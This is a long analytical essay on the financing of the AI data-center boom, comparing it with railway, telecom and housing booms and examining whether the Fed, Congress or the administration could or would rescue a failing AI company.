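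The hyperscalers' spare cash is shrinking quickly. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over twelve months. Alphabet made a $26.2 billion profit that quarter, but its capital spending was 121 percent of the cash its business brought in. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt.

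### Reasons to expect the revenue in time

The optimistic case starts with a shortage of computing capacity. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that his company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Both executives have an interest in sounding confident, but Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for computing at short notice supports their claims. Most owners today do not have a half-empty site like the one in the example.

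Business use is also growing fast. More than 1,900 customers each spent over $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Bedrock is the AWS service through which companies use AI models. Spending on it by Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) rose nearly sevenfold in a year, and the number of tokens rose nearly seventeenfold.

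Falling costs could also help. Members of the New York Fed's roundtable noted that some developers had reported lower running costs for newer models, and Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If a developer can serve a customer for a tenth of the cost and cut the price only by half, it has much more left over to pay for computing. Lower prices would also make AI worthwhile for jobs it is too expensive for today. Roberts similarly argues that forecasts of the revenue AI needs are too high when they assume that today's costs and prices will last.

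### Reasons to expect it late

The same fall in costs can hurt the people who financed the older chips. If competition forces developers to pass all their savings on to customers, the debt stays the same. Anthropic's filing already shows some of this, with price cuts and discounts taking about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, around a tenth of what growing use would otherwise have added.

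Cheaper rivals could push prices down further. The roundtable discussed a future in which many users don't need the best model and low-cost alternatives from other countries seriously threaten American companies with high energy costs. Competition was growing at home too. In early December, Amazon released an open model called Ergo, and Google's Neon was gaining users. Customers can change suppliers in an afternoon, and they seem to do so readily, judging by how soon one unpopular model hurt OpenAI. But a data center's lenders may have planned for 15 years of payments from a single AI developer.

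Businesses may also become stricter about what they get for the money they spend on AI. Roberts cites an analysis of 12,000 developers at 200 companies by the software company Jellyfish, which found that heavy users of AI cost almost ten times as much and got about twice as much work done. That may still be a bargain, because programmers are expensive. But if the last part of the spending adds little, companies can cut it without giving up AI, and an AI developer's sales would fall even though all its customers were satisfied.

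The hyperscalers' older profits are not entirely safe either. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, amid fears that people were asking AI instead of searching. Alphabet's shares then fell almost 13 percent in a day, although its cloud revenue had doubled. If AI reduces the profits that were supposed to fund it, a company may end up with less cash even if its AI product succeeds.

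Much of the disagreement is over whether use will grow faster than prices fall. If the price of a token drops by 60 percent, use has to rise to two and a half times its previous level to keep revenue the same. The Bedrock figures are encouraging. If spending by Bedrock's other customers grew as fast as the Fortune 500's, revenue per token fell by about 60 percent while revenue rose sevenfold. That growth came during a shortage and from a low starting point, so it is unlikely to be repeated every year. Still, at the end of 2026 there was better evidence of strong demand than of a glut. The evidence of demand was weakest for OpenAI, one of the customers on which lenders and suppliers most depend.

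AI revenue may still be slow to arrive. The rating agency S&P expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 樊. Some borrowers can't wait that long. CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt when Chicago Policy Review examined it, with nearly a third due within a year.

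## How the AI boom compares with railways, telecoms and housing

Railway promoters in the 1840s and phone companies in the 1990s also built before there was enough demand. They were right that people would eventually want what they were building, but many of their investors still lost most of their money. Investor losses do much less damage to the economy than bank failures, though, and the earlier booms differed a lot in how many banks failed as a result.

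### How large the AI boom is

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) estimates that the US spends about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year, on data centers and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Some of this spending would have happened without the boom. Spending above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, and he expects it to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year.

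Other estimates differ in what they cover. Apollo's estimate of about 2 percent of GDP, which Fortune (2026) reported in February, includes only the hyperscalers' capital spending, some of which goes to data centers abroad. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.63 percent is a projected average for the years to 2032 and includes power infrastructure. The March draft of his Brookings paper projected 2.8 percent, and the increase since then is about as large as the whole telecom boom in the table below.

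| Boom | Share of GDP | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | About 7% (peak, 1847) | Railway construction, as a share of national income |
| US railroads | 2.4% (average, 1865–1890) | Railroad investment |
| US telecoms | 0.8% (average, 1996–2003); about 1.2% (peak, 2000) | Telephone and fiber-optic networks |
| US dot-com boom, defined broadly | About 4.5% (peak, 2000) | All business spending on information equipment and software |
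| US housing | 6.6% (peak, 2005) | New homes, renovations and brokers' commissions |
| AI today | 2.5% (2026) | Data centers, computers and communications equipment |
| AI above trend | 1.3% (third quarter of 2026) | The same, minus what the earlier trend would have produced |
| AI, projected | 3.63% (average, 2025–2032) | Data centers, chips and power infrastructure |

The averages for railroads and telecoms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft, and the peaks for British railways, telecoms and the broad dot-com boom are approximate. Averages are lower than peaks, so the 2.4 percent average for US railroads is not fairly comparable with the 6.6 percent peak for housing. The booms also differ in length. US railroad investment averaged 2.4 percent of GDP for 26 years, which adds up to about 62 percent of one year's GDP, while AI investment would add up to about 29 percent over eight years.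 AI would therefore take a larger share of GDP than the railroads did in a typical year, but a smaller share in total.

Whether AI looks larger or smaller than an earlier boom can depend on what we count. AI is already about twice as large as the telecom boom if we count only networks, but about half as large as the dot-com boom if we count all information equipment and software.

Torsten Slok of Apollo wrote in a research note, which Reuters quoted in August, that the data-center build-out was less than half the size of the housing boom, which peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005. But he said AI investment was growing faster relative to GDP than housing investment had before the financial crisis. By Furman's figure, AI investment is about 38 percent of the housing peak.

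This comparison understates AI's relative size, because people build houses even when there is no boom. Americans put 4 to 5 percent of GDP into housing in an ordinary year, so the housing boom added only about 2 points. AI's 1.3 points above trend are roughly two-thirds of that. But most of the money for a new house goes to American builders and suppliers, while Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra data-center spending goes on imports. If both kinds of investment fell by the same amount, the fall in housing would eliminate far more American construction jobs.

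### Railways in Britain and America

In the 1840s, British investors bought railway shares by paying around a tenth of the price up front and the rest whenever the company called for it. This let people commit to buying far more shares than they could afford, and in 1846 alone Parliament approved more than 4,000 miles of railway. Share prices had started to fall in 1845, but construction kept rising until 1847 because investors still had to pay what they owed. Many families had to sell other investments to raise the money, and railway shares eventually lost about two-thirds of their value.

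The signed leases and purchase contracts of the AI build-out can similarly keep construction going after investors have changed their minds. But Microsoft or Alphabet is much better able to meet a large call for cash than a Victorian clergyman with railway shares was.

British law generally limited a railway's borrowing to a third of its share capital, so shareholders took most of the losses. Britain still had a banking panic in October 1847, and the government had to let the Bank of England issue more banknotes than the law allowed. The railways contributed by draining money from investors, but bad harvests and failed grain speculation were probably at least as important.

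American railroads relied more on bonds, many of which they sold in Europe. Jay Cooke & Company, a Philadelphia bank that had made its name selling government bonds in the Civil War, agreed to finance the Northern Pacific Railway. When investors lost interest in the railway's bonds, the bank used its depositors' money to keep construction going. It failed on 18 September 1873. The New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days, many railroads went bankrupt, and the recession that followed lasted until 1879.

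The Panic of 1873 is closer to what Schmid asked about than the dot-com crash is, though it gets much less attention in discussions of AI. It shows that a boom in useful infrastructure can bankrupt a lender that funds long-lived assets with money depositors can withdraw at any time.

### Telecoms in the late 1990s

After Congress opened the US telephone market to more competition in 1996, new companies rushed to lay fiber-optic cable. They sold high-yield bonds, took out bank loans and borrowed from their suppliers. Lucent, which made telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing by 2000. One customer, Winstar, owed Lucent about $700 million when it went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it any more.

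Internet traffic grew quickly, but much more slowly than the industry had claimed. Engineers also found ways to send far more data through each fiber, which made the glut worse. By 2002, phone companies were using only around 5 percent of the fiber they had laid. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July, caused partly by an accounting fraud, was the largest in American history at the time.

The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78 percent from its peak. Mutual funds, pension funds and insurers lost a lot of money on telecom bonds, and banks lost some on loans. But only about 15 federally insured banks failed in 2001 and 2002 combined, mostly small ones with other problems. The recession lasted eight months. According to the Bank of England, the dot-com bust contributed to this mild recession mainly through a fall in business investment.

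The Fed helped by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5 percent to 1.75 percent in a single year. Low rates then encouraged people to buy and build houses, which eased the recovery but also made the next boom bigger.

### Housing before 2008

Housing differed from railways and telecoms because households did most of the borrowing. American mortgage debt roughly doubled between 2001 and 2007, to more than $10 trillion. Banks and mortgage companies made the loans, and Wall Street firms bundled many of them into securities that they sold to investors around the world. But banks and investment banks also held a lot of the risky loans and securities, often with very little of their own money to absorb losses. They financed much of these holdings with debt they had to renew every few weeks or even every night.

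Home construction peaked around the end of 2005 and had dropped below 5 percent of GDP by the end of 2007. The economy kept growing for most of those two years, so a fall in investment of nearly 2 percent of GDP, most of it in domestic work, did not cause a recession by itself in that time. The downturn became severe when lenders stopped trusting each other, which led to the rescues of 2008. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, and more than 500 banks had failed by the end of 2014.

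US shares lost more than $7 trillion in value in the dot-com bust between 2000 and 2002, and American homes lost roughly $6 trillion after 2006. The dot-com losses were larger relative to the economy at the time but did far less damage, because people mostly owned the shares outright. Homebuyers had borrowed heavily, and so had their lenders.

### What the BIS found

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) made the best-known comparison of this kind in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, published in June. The report looked at American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. Each time, a real breakthrough had attracted more capital than commercial returns could justify. All four booms ended in a fall in investment that, according to the report, brought on a recession.

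A technology with many uses usually gets better and cheaper first, then companies invest in it and adopt it, and productivity gains come last, according to *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Fed staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). Investors therefore have to guess at the gains years ahead, which helps explain why they overshoot.

The BIS economists' method supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew. They set investment in the year before each boom to 1 and plotted how many times larger it became. According to the notes in the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the report's opening chapter, the lines stand for quite different things:

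- canal building in the United States, starting from 1835
- all investment in Britain, starting from 1843
- all private fixed investment in the United States, starting from 1921
- US private investment in information equipment and software, starting from 1995
- the capital spending of AI hyperscalers, starting from 2023

Spending by a handful of companies can easily triple in three years, while a country's total investment almost never does. The chart shows that AI spending has grown extremely fast, but it cannot show that the AI boom is bigger than the earlier ones. It also leaves out housing, the case that matters most for banks.

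The BIS also simulated AI companies competing for a market that only a few of them will win. Suppose four companies are competing for a market worth $1 trillion. If each spends $200 billion, together they gain $200 billion. If each raises its spending to $300 billion to keep up with the others, together they lose $200 billion, though each may still believe that its own chances of winning are better than one in four.

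The simulated companies also invest in one another and borrow. In the bad scenario, AI turns out half as productive as hoped, some of the partnerships break up, and companies have to sell assets in a hurry. The more they have spent by then, the worse the result, and the sector can end up losing money. The simulation is a good argument that competition can lead sensible companies to overbuild, but it measures only the sector's revenue minus its investment and debt payments. It doesn't estimate how many banks would fail or how far GDP would fall.

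BIS staff had sounded calmer in January, when *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) said the risks to the economy and the financial system appeared moderate, though it noted that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets were pricing in.

### How much an AI bust would cost

Furman estimated the effect on GDP with FRB/US, a model of the American economy that Fed staff have used for forecasting since 1996. He found that the extra data-center investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because so much of the equipment is imported. Including the extra consumer spending from the rise in AI shares brought the total to about 0.6 percent.

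Removing both would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after. Furman writes that this would be "nothing resembling a recession".

His result suggests that rough estimates based on total AI spending are much too gloomy. At Van Nieuwerburgh's projected pace, halving AI investment would cut spending by 1.8 percent of GDP. If imports made up three-quarters of that, the direct loss to American output would be only about 0.45 percent of GDP. Other construction might also recover. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, Americans spent 13 percent less on nonresidential building outside data centers and power, and some projects may have been waiting for lower interest rates.

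A column in The Jakarta Post (2026) reached a far more worrying result. In its models, a 5 percent drop in US tech investment reduces GDP by up to one percentage point in the United States, Britain and the eurozone. Even if tech investment were 5 percent of American GDP, that drop would directly reduce American GDP by only a quarter of a point, so most of the damage in these models must come from knock-on effects.

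The two results probably differ mainly in how they treat those effects, and there is some historical reason to distrust the mild one. In 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a Fed governor, used FRB/US to simulate a 20 percent fall in house prices and found modest damage, especially if the Fed cut interest rates quickly. When prices did fall by at least that much, the result was the worst recession since the 1930s. The simulation understated the damage because the model had no good way to represent lenders failing. Furman cautions that his own simulation comes from one model and isn't definitive.

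Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, treats falling share prices and lost investment as effects we can roughly estimate, but calls the collateral damage from fragile financing a lot harder to assess. Furman's numbers are a reasonable guide to the first two, but are almost no help in assessing the damage from financing.

### Is the economy becoming more volatile?

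Schmid's own bank has studied a slower effect. In *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, two of its economists, Nicholas Sly and Juan David Muñoz Henao, asked whether an economy that produces more AI has bigger ups and downs. They built on an existing method that treats the economy as a collection of sectors, each with its own history of good and bad years. In that method, underlying volatility is

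√( Σ (*S*ᵢ / GDP)² × *σ*ᵢ² )

where *S*ᵢ is the sales of sector *i* and *σ*ᵢ is how much the sector's productivity has typically varied. A volatile sector matters more as its sales grow. Sales in information and data processing nearly doubled from 1.5 to 3 percent of GDP, and the AI-producing sectors have been more than three times as volatile as the typical sector.

Muñoz Henao and Sly found that this growth raised the volatility of US output by 2.8 percent from 2019 to 2024, about 3.5 times the effect of the information-technology boom of the late 1990s. Both effects are small. If growth normally varied by 2 percentage points from year to year, a 2.8 percent increase would make that 2.06 points. The data stop in 2024, before much of the spending, and the method leaves out debt. The result is a reason to expect slightly more volatile business cycles, but it provides hardly any evidence about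 a financial crisis.

### Which bust an AI bust would resemble

In October 2025, Bank of England staff wrote that the AI boom had mainly involved shares until that year, so a fall in share prices would not necessarily have severely damaged the financial system. They expected the risk to grow if companies borrowed as much as forecast. By December, the Bank was warning that AI companies' deeper links with credit markets meant a fall in share prices could also lead to losses on loans. Companies have borrowed heavily since then, so the October view is out of date.

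The AI boom still has a lot in common with the telecoms boom. Companies do most of the borrowing, suppliers help finance their customers' purchases, as Lucent did, and many rivals are building similar capacity at once. A bust of this kind would mostly hurt shareholders and bondholders. They might lose more than in 2000, because American households now hold more of their wealth in shares, according to the BIS. The Bank of England also found that 30 companies heavily affected by AI made up 44 percent of the value of the S&P 500 in October 2025, up from 26 percent in late 2022.

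AI compares well with telecoms in two respects. Its largest builders are very profitable, as Jefferson pointed out in his dot-com comparison, and customers are using nearly all the computing they can get, whereas most of the fiber went unused. But chips age much faster than fiber, and internet companies were still using cable from the 1990s many years later. In a glut, the short life of chips would help the wider economy, because the excess would clear within a few years as old chips wore out, and investment could recover sooner.

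The AI boom resembles the housing boom in how its loans work. Separate companies hold much of the debt off the big firms' balance sheets, some lenders make loans in order to sell them, and outsiders struggle to see who ends up with the risk. The BIS warned that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. A few companies also guarantee many of the loans, as AIG did in 2008. However, AIG had to hand over cash as soon as the securities it had insured fell in price, while Nvidia would have to pay on its Ohio guarantee only if tenants failed, which would give it more time.

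The AI boom has no equivalent yet of the more than ten million American households that owed more than their homes were worth, many of which cut their spending for years. Nobody has shown that lenders are funding data centers with overnight loans, as investment banks funded mortgage securities. Money in private credit funds is supposed to be long-term, but the BIS reported that some funds open to ordinary investors have recently sold assets to repay people who wanted to leave, although their contracts did not require it. If managers feel they have to pay out to protect their reputations, investors can withdraw their money sooner than the contracts suggest.

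On this evidence, an AI bust would probably look more like the telecom bust than the housing bust, with bigger losses for shareholders and more trouble in private credit. The main doubt is whether some lender has quietly funded long projects with short-term money, as Jay Cooke did. The Bank of England gave a recent example of how such borrowing can go unnoticed. Archegos, an investment firm that had bet on technology shares with borrowed money, collapsed in March 2021, and banks lost billions of dollars because most of them had badly underestimated the risk.

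### What so few cases can show

All four booms on the BIS list ended in recession. This would be weak evidence even if the four were a random sample. If the true chance of a recession after such a boom were only 47 percent, four in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time. The sample also wasn't random. People call something a "mania" after it has ended badly, so a list of famous manias will contain few soft landings.

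Recessions were also very common in the nineteenth century. Between 1854 and 1919, the average American expansion lasted little more than two years, so almost any investment boom of that period would soon have run into a recession. The timing can also be misleading. Van Nieuwerburgh dates the interstate highway boom from 1956 to 1973, and a severe recession began in November 1973, but economists usually blame the oil shock rather than the highway boom.

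The cases are also a poor guide to when a bust might come. British railway investment peaked four years after the starting point the BIS chose, and dot-com investment peaked five years after. On the same timetable, AI spending would peak in 2027 or 2028. But American railroad companies kept building for decades after the panic of 1873, through several more panics.

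## Whether the government could or would rescue an AI company

Under current law, the Fed could not lend to a single large AI company that was unable to pay its debts. It could support the markets in which AI companies borrow if a credit crunch hit the whole industry, because the legal barriers to doing so are much lower. Congress could fund almost any rescue it wanted, including that of a single company.

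### The limits on emergency lending

Banks can borrow from the Fed in the ordinary course of business. To lend to anyone else, the Fed needs section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. Congress added the section in 1932, and it used to allow emergency loans to any person or company that could not borrow elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020), during the 2007–2009 crisis the Fed used it to lend to financial firms other than banks for the first time since the 1930s. It made some of those loans to rescue Bear Stearns and AIG.

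Congress objected to loans for individual firms and rewrote the section in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Federal Reserve (2015) then turned the new limits into a detailed rule, under which an emergency program has to meet these conditions:

- At least five members of the Fed's Board vote for it (fewer in some emergencies), and the Treasury secretary approves it in advance.
- It supplies cash to "an identifiable market or sector of the financial system", and at least five borrowers are eligible.
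- Its purpose is not to keep one or more specific companies out of bankruptcy.
- The borrowers are solvent, put up enough collateral to protect taxpayers, and pay a penalty interest rate.
- It stops making new loans after a year unless the Board and the Treasury secretary renew it.

The Fed wrote that these conditions would have ruled out its loans to Bear Stearns and AIG, and that it could not get around them by putting several failing firms into one program.

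The solvency condition is less strict than it looks. Suppose a developer owes $8 billion on a data center that would sell for $10 billion in a normal market but only $5 billion in a panic. The developer is solvent at the normal price but not at the panic price. *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), in the Code of Federal Regulations, says the Fed may rely on a chief executive's written statement that the company is not in bankruptcy and has generally been paying its undisputed bills for the past 90 days. The chief executive of a company whose troubles began last month could probably sign that. The company would still have to borrow through a program that the Fed had not set up to save it.

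AI developers are also not a "sector of the financial system", so a program for them alone would be hard to justify. A program for businesses in general would be easier to justify, because section 13(3) covers nonfinancial firms if the lending is broad-based, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability* page. In 2020, the Fed's Main Street program bought stakes in bank loans to many kinds of mid-sized companies.

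### Why a technology company would go to bankruptcy court

Dodd-Frank also lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary, place a large company that isn't a bank under Fed supervision. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires a two-thirds vote, including the chair's, and a finding that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. Designation subjects the company to stricter rules, partly to make a rescue less likely to be needed, but doesn't guarantee one.

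However, the council can designate only financial companies. The U.S. Code (2020) requires at least 85 percent of a company's revenue or assets to be financial, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonbank companies “predominantly engaged” in financial activities* applies this test to either of the company's last two financial years. To meet the revenue threshold, a chipmaker with $300 billion in revenue would have to earn $255 billion of it from finance. Neither Nvidia nor any of the hyperscalers is close to either threshold.

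The Financial Stability Oversight Council could designate some of the companies around AI companies for Federal Reserve supervision. In 2013 it designated GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, without designating General Electric itself. A technology company that moved its customer lending into a large subsidiary might expose that subsidiary to designation. The council could also designate insurers and private credit firms, since their business is mostly finance.

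Dodd-Frank lets the FDIC take control of a failing financial giant and wind it down, but this procedure has its own revenue test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Predominantly engaged in activities that are financial or incidental thereto*, at least 85 percent of a company's revenue must come from financial activities. A failing AI developer would therefore normally go through bankruptcy court like any other business.

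A bankrupt company doesn't have to shut down. Under chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, a company stops paying its old debts, keeps operating under a judge's supervision, and works out who will own it afterwards. American Airlines kept flying for two years while it was bankrupt. An AI developer could likewise keep serving its customers, as long as it could pay its daily electricity and computing costs.

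A bankrupt AI company's landlords might do badly. The company can abandon a lease, and the law limits the landlord's claim for future rent to roughly 15 percent of the remaining term, with a minimum of one year's rent and a maximum of three. If the company abandoned a lease with 15 years left at $100 million a year, the landlord could claim about $225 million instead of $1.5 billion, and would have to share whatever was left with the other creditors. Some computing contracts are for services rather than leases of property, so the limit may not apply to them. The limit is one reason a data center's lenders would want somebody to rescue the tenant, even though the tenant could survive bankruptcy.

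A bankrupt company also needs new loans to operate, and in a financial crisis private lenders may be unwilling to make them. General Motors had this problem in 2009, and the government financed its bankruptcy.

### How the Fed could help AI borrowers indirectly

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, investors sold corporate bonds so fast that even strong businesses struggled to borrow. The Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds. Seligson (2025), a law student's note, traces the program's legal basis to section 13(3) and the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law in which Congress gave the Treasury money to cover losses on Fed programs.

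The Fed's announcement that it would buy corporate bonds did more to lower companies' borrowing costs than the purchases themselves. Relatively safe companies had been paying about 4 percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow, and this premium had fallen to a little over 2 points by 12 May, when the Fed made its first purchase. A company refinancing $20 billion of bonds could then pay about $400 million a year less in interest than at the worst moment. The Fed had said that its two corporate bond programs could buy up to $750 billion of debt, but it bought only about $14 billion and didn't have to rescue any particular company.

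A similar program today would help AI companies a great deal, even if it weren't designed for them. In November, the Fed estimated that advanced computing accounted for about 31 percent of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies had issued in 2026. If the Fed supported new bonds in proportion to recent borrowing, nearly a third of the support would go to the AI build-out. The share would be smaller if the Fed bought existing bonds, since most of the AI debt is new.

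The Fed could also support the market for securities backed by data-center loans or leases. It did something similar for car and student loans in 2009 by lending to investors who bought securities backed by them. Its 2015 rule lists that program as one that would still be legal.

Weak companies would benefit less from this kind of support than strong ones. In 2020 a company generally needed an investment-grade rating to qualify for the bond program, so Microsoft would have qualified easily, while a young, unrated AI developer would have received nothing directly. The developer might still have benefited if a hyperscaler with easier access to credit had kept investing in it.

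Officials can also protect technology companies by protecting their banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many belonged to start-ups. The FDIC, the Fed and the Treasury used powers that Congress had written for banks to cover all the deposits, while the bank's shareholders and bondholders bore losses. Without that protection, many of the start-ups would have had trouble making payroll.

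### Carmakers, airlines and Intel

The government has given money to large companies outside finance several times, and each time it found a different legal route.

| Who got help | Legal power | What the government provided | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors and Chrysler, 2008–2009 | The $700 billion financial rescue law of October 2008 | About $80 billion, including support for the carmakers' finance companies | Bankruptcy, new managers at GM, and a 61 percent government stake in the new GM |
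| Passenger airlines, 2020 | CARES Act | $25 billion for wages in the first round, plus up to $25 billion in loans | No layoffs for six months, no share buybacks or dividends, limits on executive pay, and some repayment |
| Intel, 2025 | CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and a related defense program | $8.9 billion | About 10 percent of the company's shares, with no board seat |

In December 2008 a bill to help the carmakers failed in the Senate. About a week later, President George W. Bush lent them money anyway, from the fund Congress had created for the financial system. The law allowed the Treasury to buy troubled assets from financial institutions, which it defined as "any institution, including, but not limited to" banks and insurers. Treasury officials decided they could read this wording to include carmakers.

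The terms were hard on investors. GM's old shareholders lost everything, and bondholders who were owed about $27 billion got 10 percent of the new company and the right to buy more. These losses limited the moral hazard of saving the company. The Treasury recovered all but roughly $10 billion of what it put into the industry. The power the government used for the rescue expired in October 2010.

The airlines got gentler treatment, partly because nobody could blame them for the pandemic. Most of the wage money was a grant. The larger airlines had to repay about 30 percent of what they received above $100 million, and they gave the Treasury the right to buy a small number of their shares.

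The same law set aside $17 billion for loans to businesses that were critical to national security. The largest loan, $700 million, went to YRC, a struggling trucking company that moved freight for the military. In return, the government took a stake of almost 30 percent in the company. YRC, by then called Yellow, still went bankrupt in 2023 but later repaid the loan. Officials evidently interpreted "critical to national security" broadly, and an AI developer with defense contracts would fit the phrase at least as well as YRC did.

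Intel was losing money but was not about to fail. Congress had already approved grants for its American factories, and in August 2025 the Trump administration used the unpaid part to buy shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. Intel got the money without some of the conditions that came with the grants. The 2022 law behind the grants didn't expressly authorize the government to take shares in return, so the legal basis for the purchase is open to argument.

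The carmakers and Intel both received money that Congress had approved for a somewhat different purpose. Officials might therefore try to help an AI company without asking Congress for a new law. They could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries that the military needs. The Pentagon used it in July 2025 when it agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths.

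But these sums are small compared with AI companies' losses and commitments. The $8.9 billion for Intel would have covered about two months of OpenAI's operating losses at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, and it is just over 1 percent of OpenAI's reported commitments. The administration could probably find enough money to keep a company open for a few weeks while it looked for a buyer, but it would need Congress to take over the company's commitments.

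### The dispute over OpenAI's "backstop"

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised government support at a Wall Street Journal event in November 2025. KION quoted her as saying that a government "backstop", or guarantee, for financing AI infrastructure "can really drop the cost of the financing". She said it can also raise the loan-to-value, the share of an asset's cost that the owner can borrow. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she argued that a guarantee would help attract money because nobody knows how long an AI data center will last.

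Friar was right about how a guarantee works. Suppose lenders will finance 70 percent of a $10 billion data center at 8 percent interest. The owner puts in $3 billion and pays $560 million a year in interest. With a government guarantee, the lenders might finance 90 percent at 5 percent. The owner would then put in $1 billion and pay $450 million a year in interest, despite borrowing $2 billion more. The data center would be as likely as before to earn too little, but taxpayers would be guaranteeing $9 billion of debt.

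She withdrew the idea the same day. According to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments and that her use of the word had "muddied the point". Sam Altman, the chief executive, also wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers, though he said it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories.

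David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, replied on social media that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of leading models and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (Tangermann, *Trump Admin Says It’s Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*). On 7 November, unnamed officials told reporters that the idea was not on the table, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

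Sacks's answer is good if a single developer fails because its rivals are better, but it doesn't cover the case Schmid described, in which trouble spreads from one company to the next.

### What politicians proposed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in AI developers, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism for this existed. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.5 billion at an $850 billion valuation.

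A gift of OpenAI shares to the government would transfer value from the company to the government, the reverse of a rescue, but it could make a rescue more likely. The government would lose money if OpenAI failed, and lenders might take its stake as a sign that it would not let that happen.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's views matter more than most because he would have to approve any emergency program at the Fed and he chairs the council that designates companies as systemically important. In October he dismissed the possibility of "systemic" risks from the AI boom (Ruberry 2026, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears*). If he sees no systemic risk, he has little reason to prepare a rescue or to push for the precautions that would make one unnecessary.

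Many Democrats want to rule out a rescue in advance. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) announced that thirteen House members led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters had introduced a resolution against AI bailouts on 29 October. The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency Fed loans, government guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI companies and for financial firms in trouble because of AI. It calls for ordinary bankruptcy or the statutory procedures for winding up financial firms, with help for workers and pension savers.

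The resolution would not be binding, as Luckey (2026) pointed out in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*. But Democrats won the House a few days later, and Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, expects Waters to chair the committee that handles financial legislation. Any bill to rescue an AI company would then probably have to go through Waters, one of the resolution's sponsors.

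In the Senate, Adam Schiff planned a similar resolution, which Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) described as the first by a senator. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, urged Democrats to reject a publicly funded bailout under any circumstances in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026). The position also has some support on the right. In *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts*, Bolt (2026) urged Republicans to adopt it as their own.

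Some critics say a bailout has already begun. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, which give a company cash or guarantees, and covert ones, which support it through looser rules, tax relief or protection from competition. They count two recent measures as covert bailouts. One is a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and data centers, which had passed the Senate and was before the House in late November. The other is a Securities and Exchange Commission decision to exempt some data-center debt from rules on packaging loans into securities.

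The permitting bill is a doubtful example. It may well be a favor to the industry, but easier building also adds to the supply of computing, which would lower prices and hurt owners who are already struggling. The securities exemption matters more here. If it spreads data-center debt among more investors who know little about it, an AI downturn would hurt more people and increase the pressure for an overt bailout.

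### The arguments for a rescue

Friar also said that the government had come to see AI as "almost a national strategic asset", according to Dataconomy. If the armed forces and intelligence agencies depend on a developer's models, they can't let it switch off its computers or sell itself to a foreign rival. This is a much stronger reason to keep the models running and under friendly control than to repay the company's lenders. The government can block a foreign purchase on security grounds, and it can pay a bankrupt company to keep serving the military.

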